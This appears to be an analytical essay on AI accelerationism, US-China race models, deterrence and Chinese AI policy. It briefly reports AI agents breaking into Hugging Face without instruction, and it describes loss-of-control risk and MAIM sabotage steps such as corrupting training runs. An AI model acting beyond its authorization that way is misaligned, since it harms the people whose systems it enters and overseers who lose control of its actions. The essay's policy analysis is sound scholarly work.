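Even infinite wealth raises the growth-only limit to just 7.1% when γ is 2, because money can improve a person's life only so much. Longer lives do not lose their value in this way, so accelerationists who want to justify large risks should talk about curing diseases rather than growth. In a set of lecture slides, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than other people. If so, the people deciding how fast to develop AI would accept gambles that most of the public would refuse.

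Jones acknowledges that his gamble leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) added that option in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, and the corrected code shows that pausing is best under some assumptions.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

All the break-even points above leave out or discount future generations. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) gives them full weight and calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If people could settle the surrounding galaxies, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, even on a conservative estimate. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few years would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would.

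At that exchange rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point, millions of times less than the 0.76 points needed when only living people count. Someone who gives future generations even a little weight will usually want to be careful. Bostrom's two papers are consistent because they start from different moral assumptions. He had already noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people has to weigh speed against safety.

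Concern for the future can also be a reason to accept risk. Jones finds that if AI would halve death rates forever, a society that barely discounts the future should accept a 90% chance of extinction to get it, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones compares AI with no AI, whereas Bostrom compares AI now with AI later. Hardly anybody in government proposes giving up advanced AI forever, so Bostrom's comparison is closer to the actual choice.

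Some accelerationists would dispute what counts as a loss. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that intelligence will have to move into machines to spread through space. If AI successors carried on civilization, the galaxies would not go unused after human extinction. But someone who is untroubled by machines replacing humanity can't also rely heavily on the deaths of 62 million people each year as a reason to accelerate.

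### Regulators, panics and the will of the universe

The argument against central control comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, so no planner can collect it. Andreessen applies this to technology, where buyers and sellers learn by trial and error. Beff adds a comparison with evolution, arguing that a population adapts faster when its members differ more, and that regulation makes companies more alike.

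This is a good argument against letting one agency decide which models may exist. It is less convincing about harm to outsiders. Andreessen expects customers to discipline a bad company by leaving, but Hugging Face could not have prevented the July attack by refusing to buy from OpenAI. Learning by trial and error also requires mistakes that people can survive.

Andreessen cites an estimate that inventors capture about 2% of the value they create. If that is right, markets reward invention too little, and governments have a reason to encourage it. By the same logic, markets punish a company too little for harm it does to strangers.

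Andreessen's June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* treats fear of AI as the latest in a long series of scares about new technology. He wrote that AI is "not going to come alive any more than your toaster will" (quoted in Shin 2023). Nuclear power is his best example. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. The United States had about 100 by then and burned a great deal of coal instead, which kills far more people for the same amount of electricity. Excessive caution can therefore cause deaths that are hard to see.

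But people who warned about asbestos and leaded gasoline were right. Past false alarms justify demanding evidence for the next warning, but they don't justify ignoring it. A society also can't learn about extinction from its own history, because it would not have survived one. The toaster comparison is also less convincing now that AI agents have broken into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, whether or not they wanted anything.

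The last argument is that progress is inevitable. Beff draws on a physics theory that matter tends to organize itself in ways that capture more energy. Life, intelligence and capitalism are all supposed to be examples, and e/acc aims to follow this "will of the universe." In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés reports the claim in the movement's manifesto that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped."

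Even if the physics is right, it doesn't follow that the outcome is good. *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a forum discussion, also includes this objection. A reader of Beff's notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat cancer because the universe wants the patient's nutrients back. We also can't infer from a tendency over billions of years whether a company should release a model in March or September. The argument also conflicts with the rest of the case for acceleration. If nothing can stop progress, regulation is harmless and progress needs no defenders. Andreessen complains that bad ideas "effectively outlawed" nuclear power, so he evidently thinks people can stop a technology.

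A more modest version of the case for acceleration is that if one country slows down, another will build the technology anyway. That may be true, but it belongs to the great-power rivalry framing.

### What accelerationists want from governments

Advocates of acceleration want light regulation first, because people lose benefits whenever a rule makes a company wait. They support open models because they distrust central control. Open models let more people experiment, and they keep a government or a few large companies from deciding what the models are for. Advocates also want faster permits for power plants, power lines and data centers, because AI cannot spread without electricity. Andreessen wants to raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by 1,000, mostly with nuclear power. The Trump administration called for all three policies in its AI Action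 Plan of July 2025.

The argument about saving lives also supports speeding up clinical trials, a priority that accelerationists mention less. Bostrom notes that new treatments must go through long trials before they reach patients around the world. If trials are the bottleneck in medicine, faster trials could save more lives than releasing a frontier model six months earlier, and they would not raise the risk of extinction.

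### Which safety measures fit

Acceleration is compatible with safety measures that don't slow development. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed the best-known set in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). His approach, d/acc (defensive acceleration), is to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, such as vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software that is hard to hack. He also wants these defenses to be decentralized, so that nobody has to trust a single authority. The approach resembles the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Its weakness is timing, because attackers can use the same models as defenders to find flaws, and defenses may arrive too late.

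Liability is also compatible with acceleration, because it leaves companies free to act and makes them pay if they hurt somebody. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants to discipline AI companies through product liability instead of an approval system. She adds that the European Union has already chosen strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove carelessness, and that its rules start on December 9, 2026. Like any liability rules, these do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

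Safety research is the easiest measure for an accelerationist to support. With the death rate Bostrom uses and a starting risk of 20%, safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year leaves a risk of about 19% at the best launch date. Work that halves the risk each year leaves about 3%, though the best date is then two and a half years away. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. In the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $300 billion.

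Limits on development conflict with the case for acceleration. A license, a cap on compute or a compulsory pause imposes the delay that accelerationists want to avoid, and gives decisions about development to the central authority they trust least. A cap on compute would be hard to enforce without monitoring data centers, and limits on who may have a model would rule out open releases.

Counting lives saved can also justify a pause, whenever the pause reduces the risk by enough. Anyone who opposes all pauses on these grounds must therefore also believe that the risk is tiny or that pauses never reduce it. Buterin doesn't oppose all pauses. In January 2025 he wrote that if liability proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut the computing power available for AI by 90% to 99% for a year or two. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) defends pacing with the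 line "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." A serious accident could set the technology back much further than a few months of caution would, as accelerationists believe happened to nuclear power.

Sacks also accepts that the leading companies may need to slow down, as long as they do so voluntarily and ask for nothing in return. That keeps the government out of the decision but does not reduce competitive pressure.

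## The case for beating a rival, and the models of an AI race

China is the competitor that American politicians mention most. Vice President Vance has warned that Americans could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if their country pauses development to work on safety. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, has said that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind everywhere. Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect such statements in *The AI Race Isn't Real* to argue against them.

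Most versions of the argument make four claims: AI will decide which countries are rich and militarily strong, an early lead may become permanent, the rival will not stop, and so a country that slows down hands the lead to its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the argument also assumes that very powerful AI is feasible soon and that a country's security depends on who gets it first. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work.

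### What each link needs

AI will decide military and economic power only if better models make armies stronger and economies richer before the rival can copy them. Cybersecurity offers the clearest evidence. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model than in all of 2025. A hostile government could have used the same model to find and exploit those bugs.

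Outside cybersecurity, the link is weaker. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA complains that people who talk about an AI arms race skip the steps between software and national power. An air force still has to buy the software, connect it to its aircraft and train people to use it. Governments could count each other's battleships and missiles, but nobody agrees on what to count for AI.

The best evidence for a permanent lead would be a gap that keeps growing, but so far ideas have spread too quickly for that. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI then kept the methods behind its o1 model secret, but releasing the model in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. Drexel recalls in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) that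 America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. A few countries have stayed ahead in these for decades because factories and manufacturing skill are harder to copy than ideas. They think recursive self-improvement could produce a lasting lead in AI too, but only if progress kept accelerating instead of running into shortages of chips and electricity.

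To show that China will not stop, one would need evidence of what its leaders want and what they would do if the United States slowed down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. But it might start if it became convinced that the Americans were racing. Arbel and Tokson call this a "hyperstition," a belief that becomes true through the actions it inspires.

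Even if the first three links hold, the conclusion depends on how long the delay is. Raschka's figures put the American lead over Chinese open-weight models at about three months. A month of compulsory testing would use up a third of that gap, while a duty to report accidents would use up almost none. A rule that both countries followed would barely change the gap. Because followers copy the leader, slowing the leader would probably slow them somewhat too.

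### Two games with opposite advice

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, can make the argument more precise. Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and holding back. The table gives two possible sets of payoffs, with the American payoff first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the prisoner's dilemma to represent how supporters of racing see the world. Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, in *The Manhattan Trap*. The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

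| United States | China | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 | 10, 10 |
| Holds back | Races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Races | Holds back | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Races | Races | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. The United States gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. In the stag hunt, racing is better only if the other side races. If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing.

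The two games call for different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would break a treaty even if it were certain the other would keep it, so a treaty needs penalties large enough to change the payoffs. Without them, racing is the sensible choice. In a stag hunt, a country that trusts its rival wants to keep the treaty, and inspections may be enough. With the payoffs in the table, the United States should hold back if it thinks the chance that China will do the same is greater than one in nine. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be greater than one in two.

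Which game the two countries are playing depends largely on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a country racing alone in the prisoner's dilemma gets its payoff of 4 only if it keeps control of its AI, and gets nothing otherwise. Once the risk of losing control passes 25%, racing alone is worth less than the 3 it would get if neither country raced, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The exact figure means little, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter. But two people who agree about China can still disagree about racing if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

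A government can fear its rival more than it fears the technology. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence if it built one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about survival would build it. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building one below 10%, so its decision depends heavily on how much it trusts China not to build.

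### Racing to the precipice

Both games treat racing as all or nothing, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) each team chooses how careful to be. A team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

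A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 that know nobody's capability, not even their own. Each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*. But its AI now fails one percentage point more often in the half of cases where it wins, which costs 0.005. The team keeps cutting precautions until the gain no longer exceeds the cost. With *n* teams, that happens at

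*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

which is one half in this case. The race therefore ends in disaster half the time. Each team has a one-in-four chance of winning with an AI that works. If both had taken every precaution, the chance would have been one in two, so both lose by racing.

The same equations give the risk of disaster in other cases:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
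|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. So does a higher *μ*, because skill then counts for more and teams gain less by cutting corners on safety. Extra teams usually add danger and, surprisingly, so does knowledge of capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble and a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. But this assumes the information is accurate. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) warns that a country that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, so better information could help.

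When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.25 gives a safety level of 0.25 when enmity is 1, and 0.5 when enmity is 0.5. Halving the enmity therefore raises safety as much as doubling the lead. A government that tries to widen its lead by hurting its rival may gain less safety than it expects, because it may also raise the enmity.

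In the precipice model, a team loses as much from a disaster as it gains from a safe win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for a catastrophe far worse than that. In its model, two countries choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which removes the risk. If catastrophe is bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If it is less bad, and especially if the countries are level, both race. In between, a pause may hold if each trusts the other. In some cases the leader pauses but the country behind races, which is a problem for proposals that the leader stop to work on safety.

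Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are limited now but improving as people take the danger more seriously. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper assumes that a pause removes all risk, which also favors pausing.

Models like these assume that players calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants raced each other, repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate money, but added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' choices reflected their appetite for risk, but also their own early moves, their opponent's behavior and a fear of falling behind. The participants were individuals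 playing for money, not governments, and each player's risk affected only that player, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. But the result suggests that warning competitors about danger will not be enough if they still fear losing.

### Keep a lead and spend it on safety

Some people accept that a close race is dangerous and conclude that the United States should get far enough ahead to be cautious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in *Situational Awareness*, a set of essays from June 2024. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that a healthy lead "gives us room to maneuver," because the United States could "cash in" part of it to do more safety work at the most dangerous moment. It could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

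Anthropic wants the best American AI models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. It fears a scenario in which Chinese models are only a few months behind and competition discourages both safety tests and regulation. To avoid this, it wants the US government to stop chip smuggling and close other gaps in export controls, prevent Chinese developers from copying American models by training on their outputs, and promote American AI abroad.

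The precipice model supports part of this, since a leader with a bigger lead takes more precautions. But Anthropic's three requests would build the lead without requiring American companies to use any of it for safety, although Amodei has since called for binding tests and pacing. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because the same measures would hold back its competitors. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's writing to religious dogma and says it ignores contradictory evidence.

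Rendall and colleagues question whether the plan would work. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or lose a war whose damage Americans could bear. The American government would also have to want a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Finally, the plan requires a lead, and a gap of about three months gives the United States little time to use. It would have to decide when to use that time without knowing how close the danger was.

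### Deter any bid for dominance

Two months after his company ran an advertisement about winning "the AI war," Alexandr Wang co-wrote a paper warning against trying to win it outright. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues against a secret American project to build superintelligence on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. According to the paper, satellites would spot the site, and China would act without waiting to see whether the Americans would dominate China or lose control of the superintelligence.

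"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that countries will sabotage any AI project that threatens them. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack. A country could start by spying on a rival's developers. It could then secretly corrupt a training run so that the finished model performs poorly, attack the data center's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the data center. Knowing that rivals could respond this way, no government would make an open bid for dominance.

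Hendrycks and colleagues want to make the standoff less likely to end in war. They propose that governments tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs a data center that only runs ordinary chatbots. They don't think a voluntary moratorium would hold, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger the moratorium and nobody could verify compliance.

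An obvious weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that everyone can recognize a nuclear strike, while a training run that threatens another country looks much like one that doesn't. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over something that appears harmless. They think an attack would be more likely once AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, but by then it might be too late. The strategy also calls for companies to protect their models from terrorists while leaving their data centers open to sabotage by a foreign government, but better defenses against terrorists would probably make sabotage harder too.

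### Refuse to race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that even talk of an AI race could be dangerous, because it might make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners. Katzke and Futerman go further, arguing that the assumptions behind racing are reasons not to race. They argue that racing for superintelligence makes sense only if it would let a country overpower any military, including a nuclear-armed one. A rival who believes this has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. Losing control of such a system would be a disaster, and haste makes it more likely. If the project succeeds, the few people in charge of it could overthrow the democracy they set out to defend.

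This argument works only against people who think superintelligence would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country might seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson respond to that more modest goal by arguing that an American lead, though worth having, matters no more than a lead in any other important industry, and governments regulate those industries.

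Together, the two arguments leave supporters of racing with a fairly narrow position. They have to believe that AI will be powerful enough to justify unusual risks but controllable enough for the winner to survive, and that China will race whatever the United States does. All of these beliefs could be true, but together they are harder to defend than the single claim that China will not stop.

Refusing to race also has a weak point, verification. Arms control treaties are rare, partly because inspectors who can see enough to catch a cheat may also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an easier case than most, since it would not yet be part of everyday life and would require enormous data centers visible to satellites. But satellite images don't show what the chips inside are training. Rendall and colleagues add that better methods may eventually let people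 build such systems on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research, because whoever finishes first would then have a better chance of knowing how to keep control.

The critics of racing are not entirely independent of one another, since Leonard Dung is an author of *Against racing to AGI*, the paper on the triple risk, and the 2026 model of a moratorium. Drexel, by contrast, wants the United States to defeat China's vision of AI but still recommends arms control. Negotiating with a rival can also be a way of competing with it. Drexel points out that President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech made the United States look responsible and pushed the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors for other countries.

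### A government or a civilization

Arguments for racing often conflate the Chinese government with China as a whole. Drexel quotes the former senator Kyrsten Sinema's warning that the Chinese "will program the AI with Chinese values." The rules he cites require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values," which are the Communist Party's and not necessarily those of China's 1.4 billion people. Drexel himself writes that many people expect the winner to reach "civilizational escape velocity."

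Kerry McInerney, a scholar at the University of Cambridge, argues that American talk of an AI arms race draws on a long tradition of anti-Chinese racism, in which a "yellow peril" threatens the West. In this rhetoric, the two countries are civilizations bound to clash. Anthropic tries to avoid this by saying that its concern is with the Chinese Communist Party, not the Chinese people. That distinction is real, but the company also describes every Chinese AI developer as under the Party's control.

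McInerney's critique cannot settle whether the Chinese government is dangerous. The government's use of facial recognition and other surveillance against ethnic minorities in Xinjiang is a good reason to worry about what it would do with better AI, however people express that worry. But the language still matters, because someone who thinks two civilizations must clash will see no point in reducing enmity or building trust, which make a race safer in the models. Suspicion of Chinese people also hurts the United States in the race. Hendrycks and colleagues note that many of the top researchers in any large American project would have to be Chinese nationals, and they recommend making it easier for AI scientists to immigrate.

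### Safety measures that help a country compete

Model security fits the rivalry framing best. A foreign government that steals a model's trained parameters gets years of research for almost nothing. Even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to fix known weaknesses in their systems and guard against insiders. These measures protect a country's lead and keep dangerous models away from criminals. But they are hard to reconcile with open-weight releases, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check what a company is doing.

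Testing for misuse fits nearly as well, because no government wants terrorists to have biological weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the screening companies do before selling synthetic DNA. They reject the argument that requiring misuse tests would let China win. But rivalry affects which results get attention. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. This is a fair criticism, but American companies can do better than their Chinese competitors and still be unsafe.

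Armies also have a reason to want reliable AI, since a weapon that picks the wrong target or that the enemy can trick endangers its own side. In a race, they may still put speed first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the use of AI in a range of military systems, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission. Arbel and Tokson expect commanders in a race to hand machines more decisions than they can supervise, because machines are faster.

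Nuclear weapons are the most serious case. Rendall and colleagues note that several countries have given assurances that people will stay in charge of launch decisions. They worry that a weaker power might automate those decisions anyway, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. A ban on automated launches would not slow anyone's work on better models, so even governments determined to win the race could agree to one.

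## Whether China is running the race that Washington describes

China openly aims to lead the world in AI. In 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of becoming a world leader in the field by 2030. The argument for racing usually relies on the stronger claim that the Chinese government is trying to build AGI or superintelligence before the United States does. China's recent plans give that claim little support, although they don't rule it out.

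### What the official plans ask for

Three texts matter most. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), or the AI Plus plan, sets out how ministries and local governments are to use AI between 2025 and 2035. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a month earlier, is addressed to other countries. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, available in English from EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, sets priorities for the whole government.

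| | AI Plus plan | Governance plan | Five-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Use AI throughout the economy and society | Spread the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries | Use AI throughout the economy, the government and the army |
| Self-reliance | Breakthroughs in AI chips and their software | Little beyond respect for national sovereignty | Hardware and software that China controls |
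| Open models | Course credit for students who contribute to open-source projects | Open-source communities that cross borders | A stronger open-source ecosystem |
| Control | Security reviews, and AI to help monitor the internet | Ways to trace AI services and prevent misuse | Algorithm registration and action against deepfakes |
| General or superhuman AI | Nothing | Nothing | One clause |

The AI Plus plan sets targets for how widely people use AI, but none for how capable it should become. It calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, without explaining how to measure this. It covers crop breeding, factories, medical diagnosis, elder care and public tenders. A follow-up plan for manufacturing, which CSET has translated, calls for the "deep application" of three to five general-purpose large models in that sector. The AI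 Plus plan also supports better chips and very large computing clusters, which a country would want whether it was trying to build superintelligence or to put AI in every factory.

In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of experts' reactions to China's new five-year plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. Only one clause concerns general AI. EUCLERA translates it as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI," but the original Chinese, quoted in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has only "explore."

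The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a system that is useful for many tasks without necessarily matching people at all of them. The consultancy Trivium China, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A commenter on the forum post objected that the same phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. If the phrase means AGI, this plan was probably not the first to mention it, and if it means general-purpose AI, the plan does not mention AGI.

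The post suggests that officials who gave AGI half a sentence in a 140-page document did not understand what it was. They may instead have understood it but not been persuaded. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, points out that the government's 2026 work report does not mention AGI, and infers that officials see it as a longer-term goal.

The five-year plan is still openly competitive. Chorzempa notes its military metaphors, such as "storm heavily fortified positions," and its references to "fierce international competition." He finds it strikingly similar to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, since both aim to speed up AI and both favor open models despite the safety risks. The main difference is that Washington wants to remove rules, while Beijing wants the state to build up the industry.

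Foreign analysts differ on how exceptional Beijing considers AI, but neither of the two views described here implies that it is racing to build AGI. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* says the government treats AI as a general-purpose technology and prioritizes putting it to use. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, thinks Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, and warns that betting so heavily on it may not pay off.

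The governance plan is the weakest evidence of the three, because a government that was secretly racing would have every reason to publish the same document. The plan calls AI an "international public good," proposes the United Nations as the main forum for AI rules, and devotes one of its 13 points to safety. Davutoğlu's *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* interprets it as soft power, meant to make China's state-led model respectable abroad. China has at least continued to promote international governance. In July 2026 it released one plan for international cooperation on data, computing power and open-source AI, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), and another on AI ethics, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

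### A mostly Western story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race talk in 2018, went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win," but almost all the people promoting the stronger versions of this one are in the West. Many of them benefit from it through their investments or lighter regulation. He thinks there is a race to AGI, but mainly among American companies.

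Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke gave their evidence about China in an essay for The Wire China. Most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is near and think today's methods probably won't be enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched a state project to build AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch." In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an American project of this kind, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. But according to Transformer,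 Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require.

Ó hÉigeartaigh worries more that the story of a race could become self-fulfilling. The evidence for this is thin but suggestive. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society finds China's new five-year plan more security-driven than the last one, which predates the sweeping American limits on chip sales.

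So far, American pressure seems to have pushed China towards making its own chips, not towards AGI. But China's ambitions in high technology go back decades, so it would probably have wanted its own chips anyway.

These accounts are not fully independent. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the chapter, co-wrote the essay with Loke, and co-wrote the paper on which Transformer's article draws. However, the official texts are public and match what he and his colleagues report.

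### Laboratories, money and the army

Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said so publicly, and Transformer reports similar ambitions at Zhipu and Alibaba. Transformer also notes that these companies have much less money to spend than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

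Chinese developers' smaller budgets are weak evidence that they have smaller ambitions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for them to bet everything on ever-larger models, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, their restraint is partly due to these shortages, and they might behave differently with more chips. But some of the disagreement is scientific. Several prominent Chinese researchers, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, believe that AGI will need a body to act on the physical world.

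The state supports the industry generously. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centers that use Chinese chips. The finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20% price advantage when the government compares bids. Triolo reports that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms, not all of them in AI, had reached 3.63 trillion yuan (roughly $500 billion) by the end of 2025. The money is spread across thousands of companies. Sun says the state does not tell them which models to build, but makes it profitable for them to pursue its goals.

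China's military interest in AI is easier to document. The five-year plan calls for the country to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and to make it easier for the army to adopt civilian technology. American officials therefore have good reason to assume that an advance at a Chinese company could end up in a weapon, and to worry about military competition. But an army can want better drones without wanting superintelligence. The US military also buys AI from private companies.

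A secret program would not appear in any published plan. China's leaders could also change their minds. Rendall and colleagues, citing Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. If China's leaders are holding back because they don't believe in AGI, a convincing demonstration in an American laboratory could change Chinese policy quickly.

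### How the American debate looks from China

In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, and House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, argues that the two men are on the same side. The Chinese experts interviewed for the article say that both camps want to contain China and preserve American hegemony. The industry analyst Ma Jihua predicts that no American company will slow down, because they "all want others to slow down while they keep running."

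This is partly fair. Amodei did ask for tighter limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on the copying of American models. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), another *Global Times* article, cites a Reuters report that he would slow down only to the extent that American companies could keep their lead.

But the newspaper leaves out Americans who want to slow down together with China. Senator Bernie Sanders had appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules, and conservatives attacked him for it. Every expert Qi quotes agrees with the newspaper's thesis, so the article is better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese experts think. State media also tracks how China compares with the United States. The article that condemns America's zero-sum thinking reports with some satisfaction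 that the gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk to 2.7%.

Chinese officials say much the same. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, responded to the debate by criticizing "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition." Chen also quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who worries that containing China is taking attention away from safety and long-term risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh has made a similar argument, so its appearance in state media is not enough reason to dismiss it.

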